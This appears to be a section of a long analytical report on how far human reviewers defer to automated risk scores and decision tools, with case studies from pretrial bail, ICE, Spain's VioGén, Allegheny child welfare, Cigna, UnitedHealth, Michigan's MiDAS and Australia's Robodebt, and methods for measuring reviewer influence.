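The flight-risk scoring changed at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of this change from the effect of the missing recommendation. The Kentucky case is therefore better evidence of what a recommendation does by itself. The ICE case shows that an agency can change policy through a software update while the same officers still make what look like individual decisions.

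The figures from New York are more dramatic but harder to interpret. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* says ICE released about 47 percent of the people it rated low risk there between 2013 and June 2017, and 3 percent from then until September 2019. NYCLU, a civil liberties group, was suing ICE at the time. The complaint, which the court summarised in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, alleged that the New York office had also adopted a blanket policy against release around the time of the software change, so the software may account for only part of the fall.

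In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the New York office released one person and offered nobody bond, according to lawyers' figures in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A federal judge has since ordered ICE to comply with the settlement (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

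### Status or recommendation in the laboratory

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared information and recommendations more directly. They asked people to identify aircraft using an automated aid that gave the aircraft's status, a recommended action, or both. All three versions helped about equally when the aid was right. When it was wrong, people who got a recommendation did worse than people who saw only the status.

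Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how airline pilots handled ice on the aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also showed how to respond. Accurate aids helped, but pilots did worse with inaccurate aids than with none, especially when the aid recommended a response. They followed wrong advice even when they could feel that the aircraft's movements didn't match it. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found much the same in military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid gave a single best option.

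*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the pilot and military experiments but reports different results of its own. In the study, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed actions to take, and a third also carried out those actions once the student agreed. Students relied too heavily on all three aids, but they did not rely more on the ones that did more.

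One possible reason is that the diagnosis already pointed to the action. Once students knew the cause of a fault, they had to pick the matching repair from a menu. An output can therefore work as a recommendation without naming an action if its reader has only one sensible response.

The meta-analysis of 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect placed the critical boundary between information analysis and action selection. It used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1.

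| | Routine performance | Performance after the automation broke down |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments with data | +0.51 | -0.34 |
| Experiments that crossed the boundary | +0.68 | -0.90 |

Both correlations were stronger when the comparison crossed the boundary. The -0.90 correlation rests on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured recovery after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. The analysis used rankings, so the figure shows how consistent the effect was, not how large.

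The meta-analysis measured what happened when the automation stopped working and people had to take over, but a benefits official using a risk tool more often faces wrong advice from software that appears to be working normally. The aircraft and icing experiments are closer to that situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the evidence is a weak basis for conclusions about complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. They also found no difference in their own nuclear plant simulation.

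This objection is strong against using the correlations to predict how much worse officials will do. It is weaker against the distinction between status and recommendation, because Sarter and Schroeder's study tested professional pilots in a full simulator and was the only one of the four in which more automation helped when the aid was right. In addition, the Kentucky judges were doing their actual jobs.

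Research on newer AI tools doesn't settle the matter, mainly because it seldom compares scores with recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Many of the systems did the whole analysis and left people only to accept or reject a recommendation. A study in which everyone gets a recommendation can't show what people would have done with a score. Even though their designs were so similar, the studies reached different conclusions about whether experts trust the AI too much.

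### Tests for an output

An analyst can start with the words on the reviewer's screen. "Release", "refuse" and "investigate" name actions, so the output is a recommendation even if the manual calls it a score. If the words only describe the case, the analyst should ask what the reviewer could do in response. A label such as "identity not verified" leaves the reviewer little choice if the agency can't pay an unverified claimant.

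Colours and defaults are easier to overlook. A red box suggests danger before anyone reads the number in it. Wording can have a similar effect, which is presumably why Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research wants reports to give the likelihood of success, not failure. A default is a stronger kind of recommendation, since the reviewer has to act to avoid it. The analyst should count the clicks, written reasons and approvals that each choice requires. If approving a case takes one click and refusing it takes a paragraph and a manager's signature, the system recommends approval, regardless of what the screen displays.

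A score that appears on screen as a bare number also becomes a recommendation if a manual, a contract or another program attaches an action to it, so the analyst needs to trace the number through every later step. A lender that refuses every applicant who scores below 500 has turned a credit score into a decision, and the EU's highest court has reasoned similarly about scores that lenders rely heavily on.

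When these checks leave doubt, it helps to ask the developer what would change if a miss became twice as bad. The probability for each case should stay the same, but the threshold should fall. If a miss goes from four times as bad as a false alarm to eight times as bad, for example, the threshold should fall from 20 percent to about 11. Any label or instruction that would have to change with the threshold contains a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

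The analyst should also ask when the points, thresholds and recommendations were changed, and compare outcomes just before and after each change. If outcomes jump when only a threshold or a recommendation has changed, better information can't be the reason. This comparison only works when one change happens on its own, as was nearly the case in Kentucky but not at ICE.

On the pipeline map, the score, the cutoff and the recommendation each need a separate row, with the name of whoever chose them. In Kentucky, the pretrial agency built the checklist, the legislature decided which scores should lead to leniency, and the judge set bail without being told the number of points.

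## How to measure whether a score settles the human decision

A pipeline map may show software at information analysis and a person at decision selection, as in Kentucky, where a checklist produced the risk level and a judge set bail. The map is misleading if the person always follows the score, because the software then determines the decision as well, even though it only outputs a score.

To find out whether a score settled a reviewer's decision, we need to know what the reviewer would have decided in the same case with a different score. If the decision would have been the same, the score didn't settle it, however often the reviewer and the score agree. Nobody can observe the same decision made with both scores, so an analyst has to compare groups of cases and look for reasons why reviewers might not depart from the score.

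### Why reviewers follow scores

The simplest reason reviewers follow a score is that they have no other information. A reviewer who sees only a name and "risk: 82" must either follow the score or guess. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how responsible a person can be when all the information about an event comes through the system.

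Lack of time has much the same effect, because reviewers can't use a file they have no time to read. Spain's VioGén system rates the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him to the police. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a suggestion that officers question the rating less as their workload grows. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Reviewers who sign off insurance claims in bulk may have even less time for each claim.

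Fear of blame can also keep decisions close to the score. Albright's explanation for Kentucky was that a recommendation protects judges if a release goes wrong, and a bare score may do the same for an official whose manager will ask why they ignored it. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which accountability made people less likely to follow automated advice blindly. Accountability probably gives people a reason to check the score if they must defend the result, but a reason to leave it alone if they must defend only departures from it.

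Extra paperwork can limit departures from the score even when nobody fears blame. Suppose an official spends 10 minutes on each of 40 cases, which leaves 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. If every departure requires a 20-minute justification, the official has time for only four, even if they disagree with the score in ten cases. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found a related problem during two years at an American child-welfare agency, where caseworkers had to do extra work to repair disruption caused by algorithms, under the same time limits as before.

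Finally, a rule may attach an action to each score, which takes effect unless a reviewer intervenes. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, calls VioGén's rating a "pre-decision" because each level comes with preset police measures. She also points to anchoring, the tendency to interpret all later information in light of the first number one sees.

Deference is not certain, because people also ignore good advice from software, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on over-reliance mostly concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of how people will behave. Risk scores are forecasts, so officials may defer to them less than the cockpit experiments suggest.

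### What an override rate leaves out

The most common evidence about deference is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers depart from. A low rate does not by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping, as critics tend to conclude, or that the tool is accurate, as institutions may conclude.

Suppose a reviewer and a tool judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Each is right 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. For a yes-or-no decision, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

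$$0.99^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.98$$

They agree on 98 percent of cases although neither has influenced the other.

The next table compares two invented offices with the same override rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tool flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged cases on which reviewers acted | 190 | 190 |
| Override rate for flagged cases | 5% | 5% |
| Cases on which they would have acted without the flag | 180 | 60 |
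| Extra actions because of the flag | 10 | 130 |

The flag made little difference in office A but accounted for most of the actions in office B. The fourth row, which distinguishes the two offices, doesn't appear in any case log.

The overall agreement rate can be high even when a reviewer completely disregards the tool. If software flags 20 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer dismisses every flag, the two still agree on the other 980 cases, or 98 percent. An institution should therefore publish separate override rates for flagged and unflagged cases.

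Some departures from the score don't appear in the log. An official who thinks a rating is too low may change questionnaire answers until the rating rises, and the log will show agreement. Other departures are logged but don't change the outcome, as when ICE supervisors overruled officers who had ordered a release.

### Four better tests

The best test is to randomly show the score in some cases and hide it in others. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in decisions comes from showing the score. Dane County's trial of a pretrial score used this design.

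Such a test needs about 400 cases in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in how often reviewers act, and about 1,600 in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent. These figures assume the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The analyst should compare decisions at each score level as well as overall, because the score may change which cases reviewers act on without changing how many. For example, an agency that can investigate only 450 of every 1,000 reports will investigate 450 with or without a score.

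Reviewers who have seen hundreds of scores may follow the tool's scoring patterns even when the score is hidden, so comparing their decisions with and without it would understate its influence. If reviewers can't decide at all without the score, that is enough to show that it settles the decision, and no statistical test is needed.

The next best test is to compare cases on either side of a threshold, as Albright did in Kentucky, which usually requires only existing records. If reviewers act on 40 percent of the cases just below the threshold for a flag and 75 percent of those just above it, the flag must account for most of the jump. The result applies only to cases near the threshold, and it measures the effect of the flag and any rules attached to it, because the score barely changes. The test also fails if staff adjust their answers to push cases across the threshold. An unusual number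 of cases just above or below it is a warning sign.

A third option is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score. Suppose their final decisions differ from the score in 20 of 1,000 cases. If their provisional decisions differed in 25, the score changed very little. If they differed in 300, reviewers changed their decision to match the score at least 280 times. Unlike the other designs, this test shows the changes case by case, but it also affects the decisions it measures. Reviewers may defend a provisional decision because they have written it down, or put less effort into making it because they know a score is coming. Recording provisional decisions is still a useful safeguard after the test ends.

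The last test uses periods when a fault made the tool display wrong scores. If decisions followed the displayed score and not the correct one, reviewers weren't catching the errors. This test complements hiding the score, which measures how much the score influences people, by showing whether they can resist a wrong one. It ranks below the other designs because an institution can't ethically plan such errors in cases involving children or prisoners, and real faults don't affect cases at random.

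How people respond to a faulty score may also depend on the direction of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. For violent offences, judges were more likely to accept recommendations that were too lenient and tended to discount those that were too harsh. Averaging over all the errors would have hidden this difference.

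### A measure of what the reviewer adds

Douer and Meyer propose a single number for the human share in a decision. They combine the four-stage model with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain has none. For something that happens with probability $p$, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

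Let $Z$ be the final action and $Y$ the machine's output. The human share is the part of the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once $Y$ is known:

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

A value of 0 means the machine's output fully predicts the action, and a value of 1 means the output doesn't help predict the action at all.

Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer acts on 190 of these and on 10 others.

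| | Reviewer acts | Reviewer doesn't act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The reviewer agrees with the tool in 980 cases, or 98 percent. Without the flag, all we know is that the reviewer acts on a fifth of cases, so the uncertainty is

$$H(Z) = h(0.2) \approx 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

With the flag, we know that the reviewer acts on 95 percent of flagged cases and 1.25 percent of the others. The remaining uncertainty is the average over the two groups:

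$$H(Z \mid Y) = 0.2\,h(0.95) + 0.8\,h(0.0125) \approx 0.135 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing 0.135 by 0.722 gives about 0.19, so 19 percent of the uncertainty remains. That figure is not the share of cases the reviewer decided. The reviewer departed from the tool in only 2 percent of cases, but those 20 departures are hard to predict, and entropy weights unpredictable events heavily.

Like the override rate, this measure does not show how a reviewer reached the decisions, because it uses only the four counts in the table. The result would be 19 percent whether the reviewer copied the flag in 980 cases or reached the same decisions without seeing it, and whether the reviewer studied every file or picked the 20 departures at random.

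The result also depends on how much of the machine's output the analyst includes. Suppose the ten flagged cases that the reviewer dropped were the ten with the lowest scores. Someone who knew the exact scores could have predicted those ten decisions, so the human share falls from 19 to about 11 percent. Douer and Meyer's general formula includes everything the machine computes, so a calculation that uses only the flag can overstate what the reviewer adds.

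A low human share isn't necessarily a fault. Douer and Meyer modeled a weapon system whose operator is perfectly rational and combines the machine's classification with independent observations. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share fell below 20 percent, because following the machine was usually the best way to be right. When the two were equally good, the share was 40 to 60 percent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor.

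The share rose when the operator and the machine's designers disagreed about the costs of errors. With a machine three times as good as the operator, it rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when the operator's and designers' thresholds for acting were very far apart. Reviewers may therefore have a good reason to override an accurate tool if they disagree with its threshold.

Douer and Meyer assume that behaviour is stable over time, so an institution that changes a threshold in June should calculate separate values for the months before and after. The measure is most useful alongside a randomised test. If 60 percent of the uncertainty remains in cases where the score was hidden and 19 percent where it was visible, showing the score made decisions far more predictable. If the figure is 19 percent in both groups, the reviewers would probably have reached the same conclusions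 without seeing the score.

### Polish job centres and Spanish police

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software assigned each person one of three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help a job centre could offer. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Critics attributed the low rate to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the software was objective.

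All of these explanations are plausible, and the profile mattered a great deal because its link to the help was fixed. But the 0.58 percent figure doesn't show what clerks would have chosen without the software, or how often they changed an answer instead of the profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

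Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can manually raise its rating if they see a higher risk, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that police received the power to raise ratings because ambiguous questions or a badly timed interview could make a rating too low.

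The claim that officers leave 95 percent of the system's ratings unchanged deserves less confidence than it usually gets. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that Eticas had only limited data on the system. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), attributes a figure of about 95 percent to officials, possibly from the same old study. Eticas at one point restates the figure as 95 percent of officers choosing not to change the score, which is a different claim. If every officer changed one rating in 20, 95 percent of ratings would stay unchanged, but every officer would have changed some.

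Five percent of ratings is also a large number in a system this size. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that set up the current version of the system. If officers changed 5 percent of the ratings, they would have changed more than 350,000.

The Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed after an assessment since 2007.) These deaths show that low ratings can be disastrously wrong, but not that officers would have recognised the danger without a rating, which we would need to know to say that the rating settled their decision.

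The rules are stronger evidence than the override rate. *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the system's official statistics for May, lists four risk levels, each with compulsory protection measures, so an officer who leaves the level unchanged also chooses the measures. The 2025 reform abolished the lowest level, required police to collect more information about each woman's circumstances and introduced personal protection plans. Sanz Gallardo thinks these changes give officers more room for judgement, which seems right, but the level still determines the compulsory measures.

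VioGén is still in use, with 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*). On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new risk assessment that will include digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, 2026, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*). The next government will have to introduce it (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*). Its introduction would be a good opportunity to have some officers record their own assessment before they see the rating.

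### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that staff can resist a score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It uses public records on the family to predict whether the child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal risk is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

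After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, leaving out those that workers had no discretion over.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, both before and after the tool | About 45% |
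| Correct score called for the label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Label displayed | 66% |
| Label displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, other reports | About 30% |

Workers declined to investigate 34 percent of the labeled reports, even though each refusal needed approval. When the label was a mistake, they declined 43 percent. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a report with a middling score if the correct score was higher. More than half of the families in these underrated reports received services after an investigation, compared with 15 percent for other reports with similar displayed scores. The workers were therefore finding families in need, not just guessing the correct score.

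The second and third rows of the table show why agreement overstates influence. After the launch, workers investigated 71 of every 100 reports whose correct score called for the label. But they had already investigated 58 of every 100 such reports before they had any tool, so the tool added about 13, assuming nothing else changed. Since the overall investigation rate stayed at 45 percent, these extra investigations must have replaced investigations of reports with lower scores.

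The results for overrated reports are less reassuring. Outside the top scores, workers showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. They investigated 57 percent of wrongly labelled reports, a lower rate than for other reports with the label but still above the average of 45 percent. The mistaken label may have prompted some of those investigations, or the reports may have been riskier than average.

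Conditions in Allegheny were also unusually good for catching mistakes. Workers had heard the call and could look up the records themselves, so where the tool had used a zero, they could find the real value. If the tool had been wrong because an important fact was never recorded, they couldn't have looked it up. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

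The county fixed the fault, and call workers were still using the tool when other researchers studied it. Saxena and Guha summarise two of these later studies. In one, the tool's decisions were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding it. In the other, workers considered the tool unreliable and had received little information about how it worked. Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon have shut down their predictive child welfare programmes.

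### A Dutch fault and the shortage of newer evidence

A similar opportunity has since arisen in the Netherlands, where inspectors found that the probation service's risk tool, used in some 44,000 cases a year, is wrong 20 percent of the time, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Since 2018, the service had been using one of the algorithms, Oxrec, with the formulas for suspects and convicted people swapped. Oxrec also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems.

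Judges use the resulting reports for sentencing and early release, so the errors matter in themselves. Researchers could also use the errors to repeat the Allegheny study. They could recalculate each score with the right formula and check whether probation officers' advice, and then the judges' decisions, followed the wrong score or the right one. The swap affected everyone in a group, so it is a cleaner test than a fault that depended on a family's records. The test wouldn't show the effect of the missing psychological information, because a corrected formula would still leave it out.

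Evidence of this quality remains scarce. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is no evidence that the human has any effect, and they call for studies of how often people in real workplaces override AI. They also cite a review of more than 100 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest where the AI was better than the person. Some people were therefore probably overriding good advice, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good.

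### When the score decided

To conclude that a score decided a group of cases, an analyst needs evidence that changing the score changes the outcome in most of the cases where reviewers would otherwise have chosen differently. The best evidence comes from hiding the score at random. The analyst also needs to compare how often reviewers act on wrong scores and on right ones. If the rates are about the same, the review isn't correcting anything. A known reason for following the score, such as an empty case file or a required measure for each risk level, makes both findings easier to believe and shows what the institution would have to change.

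Without a causal test, a low override rate together with one of those causes is enough to conclude that the score probably settled the decision. Poland's profiling meets this weaker standard. VioGén comes close, but caution is warranted because the 95 percent figure is old and it is uncertain which ratings officers raised. A low override rate alone shows only that staff rarely departed from the output.

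In Allegheny, the score influenced decisions but generally did not settle them. Reports with mid-range scores that were too high may be an exception, because workers seem to have treated those wrong scores much like right ones. An analyst should therefore judge separately, for each range of scores and each direction of error, whether the score settles the decision. Where an action follows automatically from a score, as with VioGén's protection measures, the analyst should report the rule as well as the score, because the institution could change the rule without changing the software.

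## How to trace an automated denial from prediction to notice

A denial usually reaches a person as a notice with a doctor's or an official's name on it. An analyst can find where the decision was made by working backwards from the notice and asking, at each step, what would have had to change for the institution to pay. If the person who signed had no realistic chance of deciding otherwise, the decision was made at an earlier step.

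### Cigna's batch denials

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

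The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis, and software compares the codes on a claim with the list. Claims that don't match go to a medical director, who signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

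These volumes and times come from company documents the reporters saw. Former employees, including Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system, said that doctors never opened the patient's file. Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to explain further. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that no patient loses care, since the review happens after treatment. In ProPublica's follow-up two months later, Cigna added that any savings went to its clients. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members have since sued in California, where insurers must conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

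If the former employees are right, software did nearly everything. It acquired two codes and ignored the rest of the file. Its only analysis was a comparison, and it then used the list to select the outcome. The doctor's signature was action implementation rather than decision selection, because it only released a denial that was already waiting.

The people who wrote the list therefore made the decision, sometimes years earlier. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, having previously paid for it without review. It added the test after a company presentation estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, while former executives said that processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the denials would save money only if staff spent little time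 on each one.

Nobody outside Cigna can calculate an override rate for PxDx, because the spreadsheet counted denials and outsiders don't know how many claims the system approved or whether doctors ever removed a claim from a batch.

### A predicted length of stay at UnitedHealth

The tool in the second case, nH Predict, makes a forecast, whereas PxDx only matched codes. nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company that manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide benefits under Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. When a patient moves to a skilled nursing facility, nH Predict compares them with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will stay.

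Patients and their families sued in November 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying on the predicted date and disciplined employees who departed from the prediction. The news site STAT had reported something similar. Its entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a 17-day prediction, 1 percent is about four hours. Because the target applied overall, some stays could run long, but staff would have had to offset them with short ones.

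UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who review continuing stays. They may approve more days but not deny them. Each doubtful case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. An Optum spokesperson likewise called the tool "a guide" for planning care, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

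Even on this account, the prediction has some influence. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although it says they rely on their own clinical judgement for the final schedule. The timing matters because any review can end payment.

Suppose two patients each need 24 days of care, and each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage. The tool predicts 17 days for the first patient, whose reviews fall on days 16, 19 and 22, and 24 days for the second, whose only review is on day 22. The first patient's risk of losing coverage too early is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27 percent, and the second's is 10 percent. This difference could arise even if physicians made every denial themselves and never saw a prediction.

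### What investigators and the court have established

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the main independent source of figures. The subcommittee's staff obtained data from UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, on requests for advance approval to admit patients to a facility.

| UnitedHealthcare's initial denials | 2019 | 2022 |
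|---|---|---|
| All requests for prior authorisation | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care (after a hospital stay) | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The figure in the last row rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. But the figures are for admissions, whereas the lawsuit is about when payment for a stay ends. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. The rise is good evidence that something changed when naviHealth took over, but it doesn't show that predicted discharge dates were used as cut-off dates for payment.

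The subcommittee's closest evidence on that point concerns one patient. A naviHealth document appears to project a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied coverage on day 17. The patient was probably with an insurer other than UnitedHealth Group, because the patient entered the facility on 3 June 2019 and UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began working for its plans that July. One match could also mean that the forecast was correct. A better test would compare predicted and actual cut-off dates for many patients, especially those who recovered worse than expected. If those patients' coverage also ended on the predicted day, the prediction determined when coverage ended.

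The subcommittee also found that software can increase denials without issuing any. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, and a more thorough search can justify more denials. Even so, changes at the earlier stages altered the outcome while clinicians continued to sign the decisions.

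The court hearing the lawsuit has put off deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not to its data or source code.

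As of early December 2026, the parties are still gathering evidence. The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) restates one of their theories of damages, that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. A court could accept this theory without deciding whether any patient needed more days.

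### Michigan and Australia

Cigna and UnitedHealth both had a clinician sign before they issued a denial. Two public agencies instead let software choose the outcome and carry it out.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. When the system found a discrepancy between a claimant's record and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that former recipients had little reason to check. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud determination, with a demand for repayment and a penalty of four times the amount. The state then took tax refunds and part of people's wages.

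The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases. As the second row shows, nearly half of the findings were wrong even when staff were involved, so adding a person does not by itself solve the problem. The error rate was still much lower than without staff involvement, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages over the alleged violation of their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

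Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures, so the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, even though the person owed nothing. MiDAS made the same mistake when it spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks.

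A Robodebt case began with a letter asking a welfare recipient to confirm their income online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the scheme calculated a debt from their averaged income. The government could add a 10 percent recovery fee, take the money from tax refunds and pass the debt to private collectors. Officials had previously checked discrepancies with employers, but the scheme shifted that work to recipients.

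In early 2017 the responsible department acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who got a first letter turned out to owe nothing. That figure understates the problem because it counts only people who managed to show they owed nothing. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

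The table shows where each system chose the outcome and where a person could first stop it.

| System | What chose the outcome | What carried it out | First realistic chance for a person to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx, as former staff describe it | The list of accepted codes | A batch signature, then a letter | An appeal |
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | The predicted length of stay | A notice that coverage will end | An appeal |
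| nH Predict, as UnitedHealth describes it | A physician | The same notice | The coordinator's review |
| MiDAS, fully automated cases | A rule about discrepancies | Letters, then seizure of wages and refunds | A protest by the claimant |
| Robodebt | Averaged income | Debt notices, then collectors | Payslips from the recipient |

### A last chance to catch the error

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a person to carry out a machine's risky choices, so that someone had a last chance to catch mistakes. They cited evidence that pilots who received air traffic control instructions as text messages caught fewer errors when they could load an instruction by pressing a single "accept" button than when they had to enter it themselves.

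This is probably because a pilot who types in an altitude has to read it, and may notice if a wrong one looks odd beside the aircraft's current height and route. A pilot can press "accept" without reading the altitude or comparing it with anything. Manual action therefore catches errors only if it makes the person handle the content of the decision and the person knows something that could contradict it.

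A Cigna doctor who approved 50 denials with one click did less per case than the pilot with the accept button, and had no equivalent of the pilot's view from the cockpit. Requiring the doctor to sign each letter separately would slow the process, but it would not reveal a wrong denial if the evidence was in a file the doctor didn't open. Former Cigna doctors said the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex.

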